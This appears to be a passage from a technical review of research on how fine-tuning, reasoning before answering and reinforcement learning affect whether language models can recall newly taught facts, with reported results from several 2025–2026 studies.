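SFT on the model's own wording taught the facts as well as SFT on the original answers, but did far less damage to general ability. This agrees with the results of Fu and colleagues, who corrected only the wrong name in a model's response. Mixing in tokens from the model without the fact protected general ability further, but recall fell to 73% when 70% of the tokens came from that model.

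Smaller models did worse. At 1.7 billion parameters, on-policy distillation lowered the general ability score from 56.5% to 5.1%, compared with 14.3% after SFT and 40.3% after the half-and-half mixture. The study tested recall with the same questions it used in training, and its other test of these facts included them in the prompt. The results therefore show that the mixture limits forgetting, but not that it makes the new facts easier to use from memory.

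## Thinking before answering, and reinforcement learning

Varied training text and distillation change how a model learns a fact. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and let the model write before it answers. Asked where the author of *The Glass Ferry* was born, a model could first write "Marta Oduya" and then recall her birthplace. Many recent models do something like this by default, writing out reasoning, often called thinking, before the answer.

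### Stored facts that large models cannot recall

Thinking helps even when a question needs only one fact. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with and without thinking. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models when the study appeared in February 2026, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them.

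The study's unequal standards explain only part of this gap. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one task, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly. GPT-5 still failed to recall 17% of its stored facts on the forward questions alone, and 26% on the reversed ones. Obscure facts were also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth, but it could recall only 63% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

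Models designed for thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For facts they had not stored, thinking produced the right answer at most about 20% of the time. So thinking seems mostly to help a model recall stored facts, and less often to help it deduce or guess an answer. Even with thinking, the strongest models failed to recall 11 to 12% of the facts.

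None of this shows that SFT caused the failures. Calderon and colleagues mention training on new facts as a possible cause, but they tested finished models, and some of these facts may have been hard to recall since pretraining.

### What the extra text does

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why thinking helps by replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on 1,000 questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on 1,000 simpler questions built from templates. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the model must gain something from the length itself, as each extra token gives it more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA, the benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens and then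 shrank.

Real reasoning still worked better than filler. The researchers therefore collected the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. These facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking, which the researchers measured by sampling up to 100 answers to each question and checking whether any was right. Recalling related facts apparently makes the answer easier to recall. But Gekhman and colleagues also found that reasoning with false facts led to wrong answers more often.

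### Recognition comes before recall

In the experiment by Calderon and colleagues, models that struggled to recall a fact in reverse could easily answer multiple-choice versions of the reversed questions. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a similar gap between recall and recognition while models were still learning. They fully fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Each fact appeared in ten wordings. After every epoch, the models had to produce the facts and judge whether a stated answer was right. False statements counted for half the score on the second test, so a model that accepted everything would score 50%.

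Every model learned to judge whether the facts were true before it could recall them, even though the researchers had told the models to reason before answering. Recall usually caught up with more training, but in Phi-4 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, it never did. A developer who tests new facts only with yes-or-no questions may therefore stop training too early, and can't detect the problem from the training loss.

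When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. When they instead retrained the models with a new answer to each question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both old and new answers as correct.

### Step-by-step answers about injected facts

Writing out a step should help with chaining questions for another reason. Once the model has written "IGFBP3", the name becomes part of its input and passes through all the layers from the bottom, as it did in the training question about IGFBP3. The model can then look up the second fact in any layer, not only in those that remain after the first lookup.

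Dai and colleagues tried this with three Qwen2.5 models that had each learned 1,000 biomedical facts, asking for two reasoning steps before the answer.

| Parameters | Chaining, direct | Chaining, step by step | Intersection, direct | Intersection, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.8% | 13.2% | 79.3% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion | 11.4% | 28.8% | 79.8% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 12.4% | 39.0% | 77.4% | 39.8% |

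The largest model's chaining score more than tripled but stayed below the 50% that self-patching reached with the best pair of layers for each question. Its score on intersection questions, which ask what two facts have in common, almost halved.

Grading may explain part of that fall. The researchers marked any output without the label "Answer:" as wrong, although fine-tuning had taught the models to reply with a bare name. They also describe a general limit of 64 tokens per answer, which could have cut off some of the reasoning if it applied here. Both problems would have lowered the chaining scores too, so 39% may understate how much written steps can help. Some of the fall may be real, because a model can often answer an intersection question from one memorised fact, and an extra step then only adds a chance of error.

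### How fine-tuning removes the habit of reasoning

These models had trained for 50 epochs on answers without any reasoning, which may have made them worse at following an instruction to reason. Models that reason by default can stop doing so entirely after such training. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four such models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning section. They then measured each model's "valid reasoning rate", which is how often it still wrote a complete, non-empty reasoning section before its answer.

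On new chemistry questions, the rate of valid reasoning fell to zero for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, while their accuracy rose to between 50 and 57%, so the training would have looked successful to someone who checked only accuracy. The damage was easier to see in mathematics, which the training data did not cover. With its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote valid reasoning for 60% of the problems and solved 98% of those, but its overall accuracy was 80%. This implies that it solved roughly half of the problems where it wrote no valid reasoning. Those problems may have been harder, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

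The format of the training data also mattered. A developer can put an empty reasoning section before each answer or leave the section out. For Llama-R1-8B, leaving it out reduced valid reasoning in chemistry to zero, while including it preserved 71%. Qwen3-8B kept more of its reasoning in other subjects when the training data left the section out, although its default format includes it.

Including an empty reasoning section in the loss trains the model to end its reasoning as soon as it starts. Twist and colleagues tested remedies for this, but none worked for all four models. Keeping the empty section in the text but excluding it from the loss preserved much more reasoning in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, although Qwen3-8B learned less chemistry, peaking at 44 to 47%. It did not help Llama-R1-8B in chemistry, where valid reasoning ended at 54 or 62%, below the 71% from ordinary training with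 an empty section. Training on reasoning written by GPT-5 mini worked very well for Llama-R1-8B but left Olmo-3-7B with valid reasoning on only 22% of the mathematics problems.

Twist and colleagues did not test recall, but a model that stops reasoning before it answers could appear to have forgotten facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced GPT-OSS-20B to leave its reasoning empty, and its TriviaQA score fell from 60.1% to 45.2% with no change to its weights. When a reasoning model answers fewer trivia questions correctly after SFT, the developer should first check whether it still reasons.

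### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers it writes itself. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and a grader gives each answer i a reward r_i. The training signal for that answer is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and two of eight answers are right, then A is 1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

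*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two methods on a visual navigation task and on General Points, a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Models trained with SFT did not adapt when the rules changed, while those trained with RL did. The RL models had been through SFT first, which they needed to produce answers in a stable format.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the training data caused this failure. They used General Points and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In the usual training data, every Sokoban prompt calls the moves up, down, left and right, and every General Points prompt gives jacks, queens and kings the value 10. A model can therefore ignore those parts of the prompt without increasing its training loss.

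To test this, the researchers told fine-tuned models to use numbers for the Sokoban moves, but graded them as if the old words were still correct. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 90%, so both had usually kept using the old words. The researchers then varied the move names and card values during training, and also tried adding written reasoning to the training answers.

| Training | Sokoban, numbered moves (Qwen) | Sokoban, hardest puzzles (Qwen) | Cards, face cards worth 7 (Llama) | Cards, five cards (Llama) |
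|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 72% | 0% |
| SFT, written reasoning | 80% | 28% | 93% | 18% |
| SFT, both | 98% | 40% | 93% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 69% | 10% | 83% | 37% |

Varied prompts fixed most of the trouble with new rules, and written reasoning helped with harder problems. SFT with both changes beat RL in most tests, although RL still did better for Llama on five-card problems. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites several other studies in which models generalised poorly after fine-tuning without written reasoning.

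However, some of the success of SFT depended on earlier RL, so the comparison was not entirely between the two methods. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same games, and they kept only its correct answers. The RL results were also uneven. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT with both changes, so RL had not even taught it the original task properly.

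The slogan holds for SFT on bare answers with a fixed prompt, but Lin and colleagues show that SFT does not have to fail this way. Both studies put the changed rules in the prompt, where the model only had to read them, so they do not test whether a model can find a fact in its weights.

### Training recall with reinforcement learning

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train recall directly. The models had to answer factual questions without reasoning, and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training data. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

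| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
| SFT on the right answers | 62.4% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| SFT on the model's own right answers | 65.2% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| RL | 69.9% | 46.4% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

RL did best on every test except SimpleQA, where the model was seldom right to begin with. Model size did not limit the effect, since RL raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. The grader mattered more than model size. It was a larger model that judged whether each answer had the right meaning. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches instead, Llama reached just 32.1% on Natural Questions.

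RL succeeded mostly on facts the models could already produce occasionally. Before training, the researchers drew 128 answers to each test question. Among the Natural Questions items that a model first got wrong, RL fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct answers among the 128, but only 6 to 13% of those with none. When the original models had 256 attempts at each question, they nearly caught up with the RL models. RL therefore mainly made stored answers more likely, rather than adding new ones.

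Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang of earlier sections), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion with a stricter split between training and test facts. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts it could not recall and had probably never seen, since the two names in each fact never occurred together in a large sample of web text. They tested it on facts that were common in such text but that it had failed to recall in three attempts. The training and test facts involved different kinds of relation. RL raised accuracy on the test facts from 0 to 10.1%, while SFT on the same training facts raised it to only 0.96%. Some of the increase might come from lucky answers on another try, since the researchers had chosen questions the model failed, but the SFT result suggests that luck accounts for little of it.

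The two studies disagree about why RL works. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on its own correct answers, without penalising the wrong ones. Accuracy was 2.4% when they collected these answers once at the start, but 9.6%, almost as high as with RL, when they kept collecting new ones from the model as it trained. They conclude that repeatedly training the model on its own fresh answers matters most and that penalties add little. But when Yang and colleagues also collected fresh answers repeatedly, the method remained well behind RL, by almost ten points for Llama on Natural Questions.

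RL can also train the reasoning that comes before an answer. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for answering TriviaQA questions correctly after reasoning, and its score on new questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. SFT on the model's own successful reasoning reached 63.8%. Under exact-match grading, the RL gain was much larger, from 36.5% to 63.6%, so the model had also learned to present its answers in the expected form. Gains on other datasets were smaller, for instance from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. The reasoning was only slightly longer than before, and often reached the right answer sooner.

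All three studies tested facts from pretraining, so they do not show that RL would make injected facts usable. RL might have trouble doing so because it works only if the model gets some of its training questions right at least occasionally. Dai and colleagues' models answered some chaining questions correctly, so RL would have something to reinforce. With the Pythia model that recalled no capitals in the list form, RL might have almost nothing to reinforce unless training also included requests that the model could already answer.
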